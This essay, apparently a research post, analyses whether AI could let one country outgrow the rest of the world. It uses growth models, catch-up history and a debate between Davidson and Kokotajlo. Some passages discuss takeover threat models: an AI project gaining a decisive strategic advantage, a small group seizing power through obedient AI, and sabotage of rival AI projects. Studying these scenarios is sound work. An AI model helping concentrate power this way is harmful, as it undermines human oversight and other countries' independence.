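Britain's share of world output also rose. Tom Davidson says in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that it grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70% of world output. But at the growth rates that Nicholas Crafts reports, Britain's own output grew only about sevenfold between 1760 and 1873. Its share couldn't have grown eightfold in that time unless output elsewhere shrank, so Davidson's figure must cover a longer period or be too high. World output this long ago is very uncertain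 anyway. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry notes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that the best-known estimates, by Angus Maddison, involve a lot of guesswork before 1870.

Britain pulled ahead slowly. Broadberry estimates in *British Economic Growth and Development* that income per person grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, which would double it in about 145 years. He thinks avoiding periods of decline mattered more than growing fast.

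In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers considered whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence. The Council has a stated policy interest, since the paper also promotes the Trump administration's plans for "American AI dominance". It ranks the United States first on most measures of AI, China second and the European Union third. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, although China's public spending was an estimated $56 billion in 2025.

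The Council of Economic Advisers excludes AGI from its analysis and doesn't estimate how far incomes would diverge. It cites a Microsoft finding that seven countries have a model among the world's best 200, and that the last of them, Israel, is 11 months behind the United States. If output doubles every 20 years, an 11-month lag would leave a follower's output about 3% below the leader's. A second Great Divergence would therefore require much faster growth, or large differences in how countries use AI.

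### Countries that caught up

Britain was once a latecomer too. Maddison (2001) reports in *The World Economy* that in 1700 a third of Dutch people lived in towns of at least 10,000, compared with 13% in England and Wales. By 1890 the Dutch share was unchanged, while the share in England and Wales had risen to 62%. Germany's share rose from 5.5% in 1800 to 28% in 1890.

The United States had the world's highest income per person by the early twentieth century. Broadberry argues that the United States and Germany overtook Britain largely because they moved out of agriculture later. When farm workers take factory jobs, they usually produce more, so average output rises even if neither farms nor factories improve. Britain had already made most of this move, so it had less to gain.

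Japan began its industrial catch-up after a new government took power in 1868. Maddison estimates that Japanese incomes had already risen by about 40% since 1600, from below China's level to well above it. Internal peace had let farmers cultivate more land, and printed handbooks had spread better farming methods. After 1868, the government hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and made schooling compulsory.

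South Korea followed a similar path from the 1960s. The government gave cheap credit to manufacturers and expected them to export in return, which forced them to compete with foreign firms. China's growth sped up after 1978, when it began to allow private business and foreign investment. All three countries grew much faster than the United States for decades, mainly by adopting technology that already existed.

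But buying the same machines didn't guarantee the same results. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that in 1910 one cotton worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in India, China or Japan. Japan was about as far behind as India in this comparison, so starting with inefficient factories didn't rule out catching up later.

### Why being behind can help

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that latecomers have an advantage because they can import methods that took the leader decades to develop and start with the newest version. He thought that the further behind a country was, the faster it could grow once it began to industrialise.

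But a latecomer also has to find a substitute for what the leader built up gradually. Early British mill owners could start small and pay for new machines from their profits. By the time Germany industrialised, a competitive steelworks cost far more than those early mills, so German firms relied on large banks. Russian banks were too weak to do the same, so the state raised taxes to pay for railways and heavy industry. For automated factories, a government fund or a foreign investor could provide the money.

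Gerschenkron's argument doesn't explain why many countries that were further behind than Russia failed to grow quickly. In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), the American economist Moses Abramovitz argued that a technology gap helps only countries with enough "social capability", by which he meant education, technical skill, and institutions that can organise and finance large businesses. A country with old machines can grow quickly if it has good schools, but may not grow at all if it doesn't.

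Even capable countries can fall behind. Abramovitz compared 15 industrial countries with the United States and found that their average output per hour fell from about three-quarters of the American level in 1870 to less than half in 1950. It had recovered to about three-quarters by 1979. The world wars explain part of the fall, but American mass production also suited a large home market that other countries didn't have.

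Social capability is hard to measure, and Abramovitz used years of schooling as a rough guide. Without an independent measure, the explanation becomes circular, because one can always say that a country that failed to catch up must have lacked social capability. The concept is still useful as a list of things to check before assuming that access to AI will be enough for a country to catch up.

### Invention and broad adoption

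The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from using an important technology throughout the economy than from inventing it. He applies this to Britain's rise, to the American and German challenge to Britain, and to Japan's later challenge to the United States. In his account, the United States gained most from the machines of the late nineteenth century because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and standard parts from one industry to another. Germany led in chemicals, a much smaller part of the economy.

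Japan's experience with computers is another of Ding's cases. By the 1980s, Japanese firms were among the best in the world at making chips and electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it didn't. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, Ding's explanation is that American firms in many industries used computers more productively because they could hire from a larger pool of software engineers and computer scientists.

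Ding asks how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. He told ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, that he wasn't trying to fully explain why Britain became a great power. That limit is sensible because there are only a few great powers to compare, which makes it hard to separate the effects of broad technology adoption from those of war, population or natural resources.

Wellisz (2024) concludes in another review, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, that no country can monopolise a technology as general as AI, so governments should invest in engineering skills and widespread use. That seems reasonable for today's AI, but AGI would weaken the argument for investing in skills, because a country could rent digital engineers instead of training human ones.

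### When can followers overtake?

Latecomers usually catch up by copying the leader. They can sometimes do better by adopting a new technology while the leader keeps the old one, which economists call leapfrogging.

Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon published the best-known model of how a latecomer can overtake a leader in 1993. Suppose workers in the leading country earn $30 an hour and make 10 parts an hour with a familiar technology, so each part costs $3. Workers in the follower country earn $10 an hour but are inexperienced and make three parts an hour, so each part costs $3.33. A new technology then appears with which anyone can make six parts an hour at first. It would raise the leader's cost to $5 a part but cut the follower's to $1.67, so only the follower adopts it. If practice eventually raises output to 20 parts an hour, the follower can pay workers $40 an hour and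 still make each part for $2.

The model requires a large difference in wages and a new technology that looks worse to experienced producers at first, makes little use of their experience, and eventually becomes much better than the old one. Firms in the model compare only present costs, because other firms share the benefits of what they learn. A government that expected the later gains could pay firms to switch early.

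AI development doesn't fit these conditions well. A new model is often immediately better than the previous one, and experience from training one model helps with the next. Low wages also matter less when machines do the work. Automated factories fit better, since a country with productive old factories might hesitate to replace them, as many American firms hesitated to replace steam power.

In 1988, Carlota Perez and Luc Soete compared how hard it is to enter an industry at different times and reached a related conclusion, that followers have the best chance near the beginning if they already have enough scientists, engineers and infrastructure. Early on, nobody has much practical experience, universities hold much of the relevant knowledge, and production is often small. Later, the leading firms know far more than newcomers and build larger plants. Once the technology is mature, a newcomer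 can buy the equipment, but there is less growth left. Followers who enter early also have to keep improving the technology, or they will soon fall behind again.

The cheap early period seems to be over for the most advanced AI models. The cost of training them grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2024, according to estimates cited by the Council of Economic Advisers. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. Fully automated factories hardly exist yet, so newcomers may still have a chance there, but only if they can afford the machines.

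Countries can also leapfrog as users. The White House economists point out that many developing countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. This gave people better communications, but it didn't turn most of those countries into phone manufacturers.

### A simple model of catching up

A model published by Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps in 1966 helps to show how the leader's speed affects followers. Let T be the leader's level of technology and A the follower's. Suppose the follower closes a fraction c of the gap each year, so its technology improves by c(T − A). Its growth rate is then

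c(T/A − 1).

A follower close to the leader grows slowly, because it has little left to copy. As the leader moves ahead, the follower has more to copy and grows faster. If the leader grows at a constant rate g, the gap stops widening when the follower grows at g too. Setting the two rates equal gives

A/T = c/(c + g).

With c at 5% and g at 2%, the follower settles at 5/7, or 71%, of the leader's level. If g rises to 30%, the follower settles at 5/35, or 14%. The table also gives the follower's lag.

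| Leader's growth rate (g) | Share of the gap closed each year (c) | Follower's relative level | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 71% | 17 |
| 10% | 5% | 33% | 11 |
| 30% | 5% | 14% | 6.5 |
| 30% | 20% | 40% | 3.1 |
| 30% | 75% | 71% | 1.1 |

If the leader's growth suddenly rose from 2% to 30%, with c fixed at 5%, the follower's lag would shrink from 17 years to 6.5, but it would end up much further behind in technology. A shorter lag alone therefore does not show that a country is catching up. The follower's technology level relative to the leader's would halve in less than three years.

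If c rises in proportion to g, the follower's relative position doesn't change. A follower facing 30% growth would have to close the gap 15 times as fast as before to stay at 71%. Nelson and Phelps thought that c depends on education, which rarely improves that quickly. AI could also make copying faster, but we can't use the model to estimate by how much.

One optimistic result of the model is that the follower eventually grows as fast as the leader, however small c is. Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel later studied a version in which the follower's growth rate from copying is c(1 − A/T), which can never exceed c. If copying is the follower's only source of growth, it settles at 1 − g/c of the leader's level when c is larger than g. With c at 5% and g at 2%, that is 60%. But if g rises to 30%, the follower still can't grow by more than 5% a year, and its level relative to the leader's falls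 towards zero.

Which version is closer to the truth matters a great deal when growth is very fast. ChatGDP reproduces Rasmus Andersen's comments on a draft. He objects to models in which every follower eventually completes the leader's path, pointing out that many countries still haven't fully adopted electricity or computers. This fits the pessimistic version better, although war or bad government can also stop a country from catching up, and neither version includes them.

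### Arrival and use

Comin and Mestieri provide the most useful evidence on how technologies spread between countries. They studied 25 technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries. For each technology, they estimated how many years after its invention it reached a country and how intensively the country then used it. They inferred late arrival when a country's curve of use over time had the usual shape but started later, and less intensive use when the curve stayed lower even after many years.

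They found an average arrival lag of 42 years, ranging from 130 years for spinning machines to six for the internet. The table uses the trend lines they fitted to their estimates.

| Year of invention | Arrival lag in Western countries | Arrival lag elsewhere | Use elsewhere as a share of Western use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

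New technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how much the two groups use them has grown. Comin and Mestieri find that late arrival explains a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and that unequal use explains the divergence in the twentieth. They calculate that together these account for about three-quarters of the increase in the income gap since 1820.

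The estimates allow for income, so the trend in use isn't simply a result of poor countries buying less of everything. The trend also holds under several changes to the method. But it explains only about a tenth of the variation across technologies and countries outside the West, so it's a poor guide to any single technology. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged, and their calculation for incomes assumes that their 25 technologies represent all the others.

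AI seems to follow the same pattern so far. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a good chatbot soon after its release, but the Council of Economic Advisers cites a World Bank finding that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of generative AI use in 2024. Middle-income countries accounted for about half, more than their share of the world economy. Countries poorer than the leader can therefore still use AI widely, but a lack of reliable electricity often prevents it.

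### What separated the successes from the failures?

Access to foreign technology was necessary for catching up, but many countries had access and still fell behind. Countries that succeeded could also operate what they imported, keep investing in more of it, and spread it beyond a few modern factories. Japan and South Korea had governments that could build schools and railways and help firms raise capital. Countries without these abilities often had a few modern mines or railways while most people went on working as before.

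Low wages also helped latecomers, mainly by getting them started. Andersen notes that successful latecomers used low wages to sell goods abroad, then reinvested the earnings in machines. He worries that AI could close this route by automating low-wage work. Latecomers that already have factories and engineers would lose less than countries that have yet to industrialise.

The successful latecomers also had time to catch up because the leader was growing slowly. Suppose a country starts at a tenth of the leader's income and grows by 8% a year, about as fast as the most successful latecomers at their best. It catches up in about 40 years if the leader grows by 2% a year, but falls further behind every year if the leader grows by 10%. No country has had to catch up with a leader growing that fast for decades, so even South Korea's record doesn't show that a latecomer could catch up during an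 industrial explosion.

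## If the two processes overlap, could a short lead become permanent?

If the two processes overlap, latecomers wouldn't have decades to copy the leader, because the leader's factories would multiply while the latecomers' AI was still behind. Tom Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo both think one country might end up with most of the world's output this way. Davidson's argument depends mainly on the size of the leader's economy, and Kokotajlo's on a lead of a few months in AI.

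### How a larger economy could pull away

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson argues that AGI would let a country turn output into labour, so larger economies would grow faster. This is the reason for his hyperbolic equation,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

in which the growth rate is always k times current output. At first he assumes that countries don't trade or copy each other.

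Suppose k is 0.01, t is measured in years, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. After 40 years, the larger one produces 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 and the smaller one 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67. The ratio of their outputs has risen from 2 to 6, and after 49 years it reaches 51.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 | 4% |
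| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 10% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 | 100% |

The follower's growth also speeds up throughout. The follower reaches an output of 2, where the leader began, in year 50, and is always 50 years behind on the same path. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's rises because the leader's output doubles more and more times within that 50-year gap.

Davidson gives a more realistic example in a footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. If the leader's economy is 50% larger and both countries grow at about 3% a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower and more than 99% of their combined output. A six-month lead would have the same effect only if output doubled every 26 days.

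The equation is also near the aggressive end of Davidson's own estimates. In it, the growth rate doubles each time output doubles, but he and Rose Hadshar thought that for robots, output might have to double anywhere from one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, a leader that starts twice as large as the follower is only 7.5 times as large after growing fiftyfold, and has to grow about a thousandfold to be 47 times as large.

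### Trade and the need for a majority

Small rich countries such as Denmark haven't fallen far behind the United States, although the equation implies they should have. They trade with larger economies and use technology from around the world. Davidson says that when countries trade freely, it is the whole trading bloc that grows faster as it gets bigger.

This makes it much harder for one country to outgrow the world. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. It also couldn't demand better terms by threatening to stop trading, because its share would then shrink towards zero. But a country or bloc with more than half of world output can refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else, so it can insist on terms that keep it ahead.

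Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly give the United States that majority. He draws an analogy with Britain, whose share of world output, by his figures, rose eightfold from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. He applies the eightfold increase to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, because multiplying America's 25% share by eight would give an impossible 200%. The ratio is now 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, a share of a little over 70%. China has about 20% of world output, a ratio of 1 to 4, so the same increase would give it two-thirds.

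The comparison is weak evidence that either country would get so far. Steam engines did little for British industry until more than half of the 400 years had passed. Britain's share of world output also rose by only seven percentage points, whereas the United States' share would have to rise by nearly 50.

A bloc could start with a majority without any such rise. Davidson puts the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These shares add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if any one member left.

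### Could the leader manage alone?

The equation treats output as a single quantity, but an economy needs thousands of different products, and no country makes all of them. A country that cut itself off would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chip-printing machines before it could make advanced chips.

Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss of output from ending trade. In his example, every country's output falls to a third, so a country that produced most of the world's output still does. Recovering takes about 1.6 doublings, or 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell, or threaten to withdraw to get a better deal.

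This reply is convincing only if the losses are about equal. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output, and ending trade cuts its output to a third of its previous level but everyone else's only to half. Both sides then produce the same amount, and the leader has lost its majority. Losses could easily be unequal if other countries controlled a few essential products, such as advanced chips. The leader would also recover quickly only if output were already doubling very fast, so it would do better to wait until late in an industrial explosion before cutting itself off.

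### Keeping technology from spreading

Davidson considers copying the strongest objection to his argument. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart or read about it. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they get from a rival's model. Keeping every phone, chip and robot out of foreign laboratories also seems unrealistic.

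He also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology. AI that does mental work is most valuable alongside workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services abroad. An American system might show German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have, and those robots would build the next generation of robots in Germany. Germany could tax the output even if American companies owned the factories.

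An American government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many of these sales, even though each would make the country richer. The buyer and seller both gain from a sale, but other people in the buyer's country also learn from it how to make the product. The seller has no reason to worry about this. Only a government would, and to prevent it, the government would have to make its own citizens poorer for a while in exchange for a larger share of a smaller world economy. Davidson thinks many Americans would object to imposing such bans on other democracies.

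Davidson sees two ways it might happen anyway. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, letting it block sales at will. Or the United States and its allies could extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China led in AI. He considers the allied bloc the most likely route, but is unsure whether copying would stop it from reaching 90% of world output.

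### Would a winning bloc stay together?

If a bloc can outgrow the rest of the world, some of its members could later use the same strategy to outgrow the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form a bloc at all.

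Davidson replies that members might take the risk, share an ideology that no smaller group could use against the rest, or use AI to make promises they couldn't break. He adds that if a single country had outgrown the world, its government could stop parts of it from splitting off. He finds the replies about shared ideology and government power the most persuasive.

But government power wouldn't protect the allied bloc, which has no common government. By Davidson's figures, the United States and Australia together would have more than half of the bloc's output and could outgrow the other members. The European Union and Japan would have good reason to want guarantees before joining, and nobody knows yet whether AI could make such guarantees reliable.

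### Kokotajlo's case for a six-month lead

Kokotajlo made a stronger claim in the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if AI progressed as fast as in his scenario AI 2027, China or perhaps even Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The country wouldn't need to start with half of world output, because it could reach that share before its rivals' AI caught up.

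He illustrated this with an unlikely case in which Israel has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything, and the United States needs another six months to develop it. Israel sells software, drug designs, films and consulting to the rest of the world and spends the income on minerals and other materials. It converts factories to make cheap, effective robots. By the time American companies are converting their first factories, Israel has advanced factories producing large numbers of advanced robots. It then has more than half of the world's output, "weighted towards usefulness-for-future-growth", and can stop trading and outgrow everyone else.

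Kokotajlo recognized that the United States in the example would probably catch up in AI quite quickly if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power, so he simply assumed a six-month gap. A lead in AI is more likely to last if the leader also has a large share of the world's chips.

The table shows how quickly a leader's productive capital would have to double to grow from its starting share of the world total to half before its lead ran out. It assumes that all of the leader's capital multiplies and that capital everywhere else stays the same. The starting shares of 25% and 20% are the American and Chinese shares of world output, and 0.5% is roughly Israel's.

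| Leader's starting share | Doublings needed | Doubling time with a six-month lead | Doubling time with a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 15 months |
| 20% | 2 | 3 months | 12 months |
| 0.5% | 7.6 | 24 days | 3.1 months |

These speeds are much faster than most estimates for the first years of an industrial explosion. Forethought expects robots to double about once a year at first, and in Damon Binder's model the first doubling of a whole economy takes several years. On those figures, a six-month lead isn't enough even for the United States. A two-year lead might be, but only if the leader had already built the right mix of industries.

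Weighting capital by its usefulness for future growth somewhat strengthens Kokotajlo's argument. If ordinary factories are nearly useless for making advanced robots, the first country to build automated factories starts with almost all the capital that matters. But followers would soon build their own. If two equally large countries started six months apart and their automated factories doubled every year, the leader would have about 59% of the two countries' total. A much smaller leader would have less than half, and a large country facing several capable rivals might too.

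Davidson accepted that a leader could outgrow the world if it had more than half of useful physical capital within six months of the end of the software explosion. He doubted that anyone could know whether capital would double in less than three months so soon after the explosion. He thought such fast doubling was more likely if the explosion came later, because robots would have had longer to improve. Kokotajlo said in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview recorded in September 2025, that AGI could arrive by 2029. Davidson's point counts somewhat against him, because AI would probably have few robots to direct after an early software explosion.

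Kokotajlo replied that superintelligence might not need ordinary robots. It could use theory to design very small self-copying machines, then run just enough experiments, in thousands of laboratories at once, to choose between the best designs. He put the chance of this taking under three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. That chance is too large to ignore, but an argument that depends on such speed doesn't show that a six-month lead would usually be enough.

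### What AI 2027 assumes about speed

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that the scenario is so fast because it assumes better researchers can get more out of the chips they have, so scarce computing power wouldn't hold AI research back much. By this account, about half of the growth in AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If algorithms improved ten times as fast while computing power stayed the same, AI would still progress five times as fast as before.

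That calculation assumes that algorithms can improve ten times as fast without more chips for experiments, which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu doubt. It also leaves out factories. AI could progress five or even 100 times as fast while construction took about as long as it does now, in which case the two processes would happen in sequence rather than overlap. Kokotajlo therefore needs a separate reason to expect factories to speed up too, and his main one is that superintelligence would find much faster ways to build things.

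### Can followers copy fast enough?

A leader with very fast factories might not stay ahead if others could quickly copy its technology, but Kokotajlo argued that copying wouldn't speed up along with invention. If a country progressed 100 times as fast as normal, foreign engineers would still need about as long as before to buy a new product, take it apart, and work out how to make it.

Davidson replied that fast growth would speed up copying too, because goods would travel and spread through the economy faster. He also saw no reason why AI should help inventors more than imitators. Unlike an inventor, an imitator can learn from the product itself, or at least from a public demonstration.

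Kokotajlo then realised that they had been imagining different followers. He agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil had their own superintelligent workers, copying might also speed up almost 100 times, but he was thinking of followers with much weaker AI or none at all. In AI 2027, when the leader's AI makes algorithmic research 100 times as fast, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. He estimated by eye that later in the scenario the leader's AI would still speed up research about 100 times as much as the follower's, but admitted that algorithmic research was only a rough stand-in for copying products.

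Suppose a product takes human engineers a year to copy, and the leader's AI works 100 times as fast as they do. Followers with equally fast AI could copy the product in about four days. If their AI worked only ten times as fast as human engineers, they would need about five weeks, during which the leader would make ten years' worth of ordinary progress. Without AI they would need the full year, and the leader would make a century's worth of progress in that time.

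Davidson largely accepted this for a software explosion as fast as the one in AI 2027. He estimated that a six-month lead would then mean a gap of about a millionfold in effective compute. That might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much more capable and thinking four times as fast. So he thought it plausible that Germany couldn't copy new products quickly enough using Chinese AI that was six months behind.

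Germany might still be able to use the best AI, however. If two American companies had equally good systems, or one company sold access through many others, competition could lead them to sell German firms the best AI, even for copying American products. A company that sold AI to everyone and made no other products would lose nothing when one customer copied another, but a single company that developed most new American technology itself would have a strong reason not to sell to German firms. Being able to rent the leader's best AI may therefore matter more to followers than how quickly they can build their own.

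They disagree about copying mostly because they disagree about how far behind the follower's AI would be. In AI 2027, progress is 100 times as fast as normal, so a six-month lag equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Davidson estimates that a software explosion would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, which would make the same lag equal to 18 months of ordinary progress. If he has underestimated the explosion and it fits ten years into one, the lag would equal five years. American and Chinese companies have differed by that much for years, and followers have kept copying.

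### Secrecy and the length of a lead

Kokotajlo also expected fewer secrets to get out. AI would replace the people who know them, leaving foreign spies no one to recruit, and companies could stop AI from leaking secrets more easily than they can stop a whole industry of people. A leader with better AI would also be harder to hack. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought most technology spreads through sales and publications.

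The point about secrecy goes back to Kokotajlo (2019), *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which assumed slower progress than AI 2027. Kokotajlo imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. In the faster future, a lead equivalent to those 30 years would be between four months and three years, and might therefore be enough. He put the chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world at more than 30%.

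Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep its secrets better, since it has far fewer people who might leak than a whole economy does. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took another four years to build an atomic bomb.

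He later found that he had made a serious mistake in the essay by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 30 secret ideas and its rival discovers ten ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If everyone then discovers ideas ten times as fast, the same 30 secrets give the company a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 300 secrets.

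If both companies keep everything secret, the lead in time stays the same, because each discovers ideas faster as it learns more. But if most of the leader's progress comes from ideas that everyone can use, the lead shrinks as progress speeds up. Davidson's 14-year lead likewise stays at 14 years only if the follower has to rediscover everything by itself, so copying is a serious problem for his argument.

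### Making a temporary lead last

Even a leader that produced 99% of world output could lose its position once its growth slowed and followers caught up. Kokotajlo accepted that Israel would have to use its advantage before then, either by taking territory or by expanding into space.

He thought that in the past century, a 20-year lead in military technology, or at most 40, had been enough for a small country to defeat a large one. If research ran at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at the normal speed. But factories would still have to build the new weapons, so faster research alone wouldn't give an army 50 years' worth of new equipment.

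Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country destroy its rivals' nuclear forces before they could strike back. He called this more speculative. A follower with nuclear weapons could therefore become economically insignificant and still keep its independence for some time.

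A leader might also try to stop its rivals from catching up in AI. If it expected another country to have equally good AI in six months, it could use those months to sabotage that country's projects or persuade governments to restrict them. Davidson considered this perhaps Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because a lead that lasted for years would matter even if factories multiplied slowly. The length of the lead would also depend partly on what the leader chose to do, so it can't be estimated from the current gap between AI companies alone.

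A country could use space to make its economic lead permanent without taking anything from anyone. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's energy could eventually have an economy far larger than all those on Earth combined. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson treats this as a separate argument from the one about ever faster growth.

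Claiming the solar system's resources in proportion to economic output can preserve a country's dominance but can't create it. Suppose a country has 90% of world output and takes 90% of the resources. Its share hasn't changed, but followers can no longer catch up just by copying its technology, because they have only a ninth as much energy and material to use it on. A country with 60% of world output that took 60% of the resources would remain the largest economy but wouldn't become more dominant.

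A short lead could create dominance only if it let a country take nearly everything. The first country to build a self-copying industry in space might be able to do that, since its factories could multiply before anyone else's arrived. Other countries might see this coming and try to stop it while they still could. The leader could promise to respect their independence, but they would have to decide whether to believe it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it would be hard to enforce against the only country there.

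Much depends on how long it would take to reach that stage. A country might begin expanding into space well before its industry used all the sunlight that reaches Earth, but it would still need to build rockets, power stations and factories that work without people. A leader whose AI was six months ahead at the start would have to keep some of its advantage throughout this construction, and followers whose AI caught up early could build their own spacecraft.

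## If industrial growth comes later, could trailing countries catch up in the meantime?

Trailing countries could catch up if AI progress levelled off, they soon had AI about as good as the leader's, and most industrial growth was still to come. Tom Davidson raised this possibility in the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, using Germany as an example. They would miss some growth while their AI was behind, but they could still share in the rest.

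Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that trailing countries might catch up or nearly catch up if a software explosion naturally fizzled out and industry then grew gradually for many years. He thought they would still end up "substantially worse off in relative terms than they were when they started", though not obsolete. But he expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so he and Davidson mainly disagree about whether there would be a period in which trailing countries could catch up.

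### The four points of disagreement

Davidson ended the exchange with four questions that he thought the disagreement depended on: how large the software explosion is, how fast industry is growing when that explosion ends, how long the leader is the only one with superintelligence, and whether the leader can keep nearly all the gains from trading with the companies it relies on.

The four answers are likely to be correlated. A larger software explosion would help the leader design better robots, take rivals longer to match, and probably make the leader's AI a better negotiator. Suppose each question has an even chance of favouring followers. If the four were independent, the chance that all of them favour followers would be one in 16. If they all depended only on the size of the software explosion, it would be one in two.

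Davidson's example for the last question was ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. An AI company with superintelligence could improve those machines much faster with ASML's help than without it. But ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and make a deal with the second company to develop superintelligence.

Kokotajlo thought the AI company could get around this in less than six months by stealing ASML's data, buying ASML, hiring away its staff, or paying its suppliers to build the machines elsewhere. Davidson doubted it could happen that fast, because ASML keeps many of its secrets in its employees' heads and on computers with no internet connection, and its factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output. He accepted that ASML's position would be much weaker if the leader could stop anyone else from developing superintelligence for years,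 since ASML would then have no other developer to wait for.

They also disagreed about what followers could buy with their earnings. Davidson expected them to buy AI and new technology. Kokotajlo replied that the leader would keep its best systems and sell only the second-best. Those might still be good enough to run a factory, so his reply is stronger for a race into space than for ordinary industrial growth.

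### Would AI progress level off for long enough?

Trailing countries could have a chance to catch up even if AI progress continues, as long as it slows enough that being six months behind hardly matters in a factory. Forethought cites an estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, being six months behind means having about a third as much effective compute as the leader. Davidson estimated that in the AI 2027 scenario, the same lag would mean having a millionth as much. A return to the pace of the mid-2020s might therefore be enough of a slowdown.

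The pause might not last. In Forethought's bumpy scenario, AI speeds up again when better chips and new chip factories arrive, which could end trailing countries' chance to catch up. The country that could build chip factories fastest might then lead in AI, even if it had trailed in software. Davidson suggests in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that China would be more likely to reach half of world output if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-up.

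Followers have worse prospects in a RAND model. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. The leader has a head start of between three months and two years, which then fades. In about half of the 4,000 simulations, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The economic forces in the model brought the two back towards equality in only about a fifth of the simulations.

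These shares depend on the ranges from which the model draws its parameters, so they aren't probabilities. The parameter that matters most by far is the rate at which a gap in AI quality grows or shrinks by itself. The model draws this rate uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50 a year, so in five-eighths of the simulations the gap tends to widen by itself. The rate was positive in 96% of the simulations that ended with a hundredfold difference in income.

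The number also stays the same for all 20 years, so the model can't produce a software explosion that lasts a year and then fizzles out, as in Davidson's example. The simulations are better evidence of what would happen if AI never leveled off than of how likely AI is to keep improving that way.

Sytsma also describes a "scaling wall" case, in which gaps in AI quality, use and hardware all shrink at a rate of 0.25 a year. If we ignore the weak links between these gaps, a fourfold gap would fall to twofold in just under three years, and to 1.4-fold in the three years after that. The follower catches up, but slowly if industry is doubling every year.

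Levelling off isn't always enough for followers to catch up, either. In 82 of the simulations with a hundredfold difference, the gap in AI quality would have shrunk if nothing else had affected it. The leader pulled away anyway, nearly always because it spent its extra income on hardware, used it to run more AI, and learned from using that AI. This generally took longer than the roughly ten years an explosive lead needed, so followers had more time to respond.

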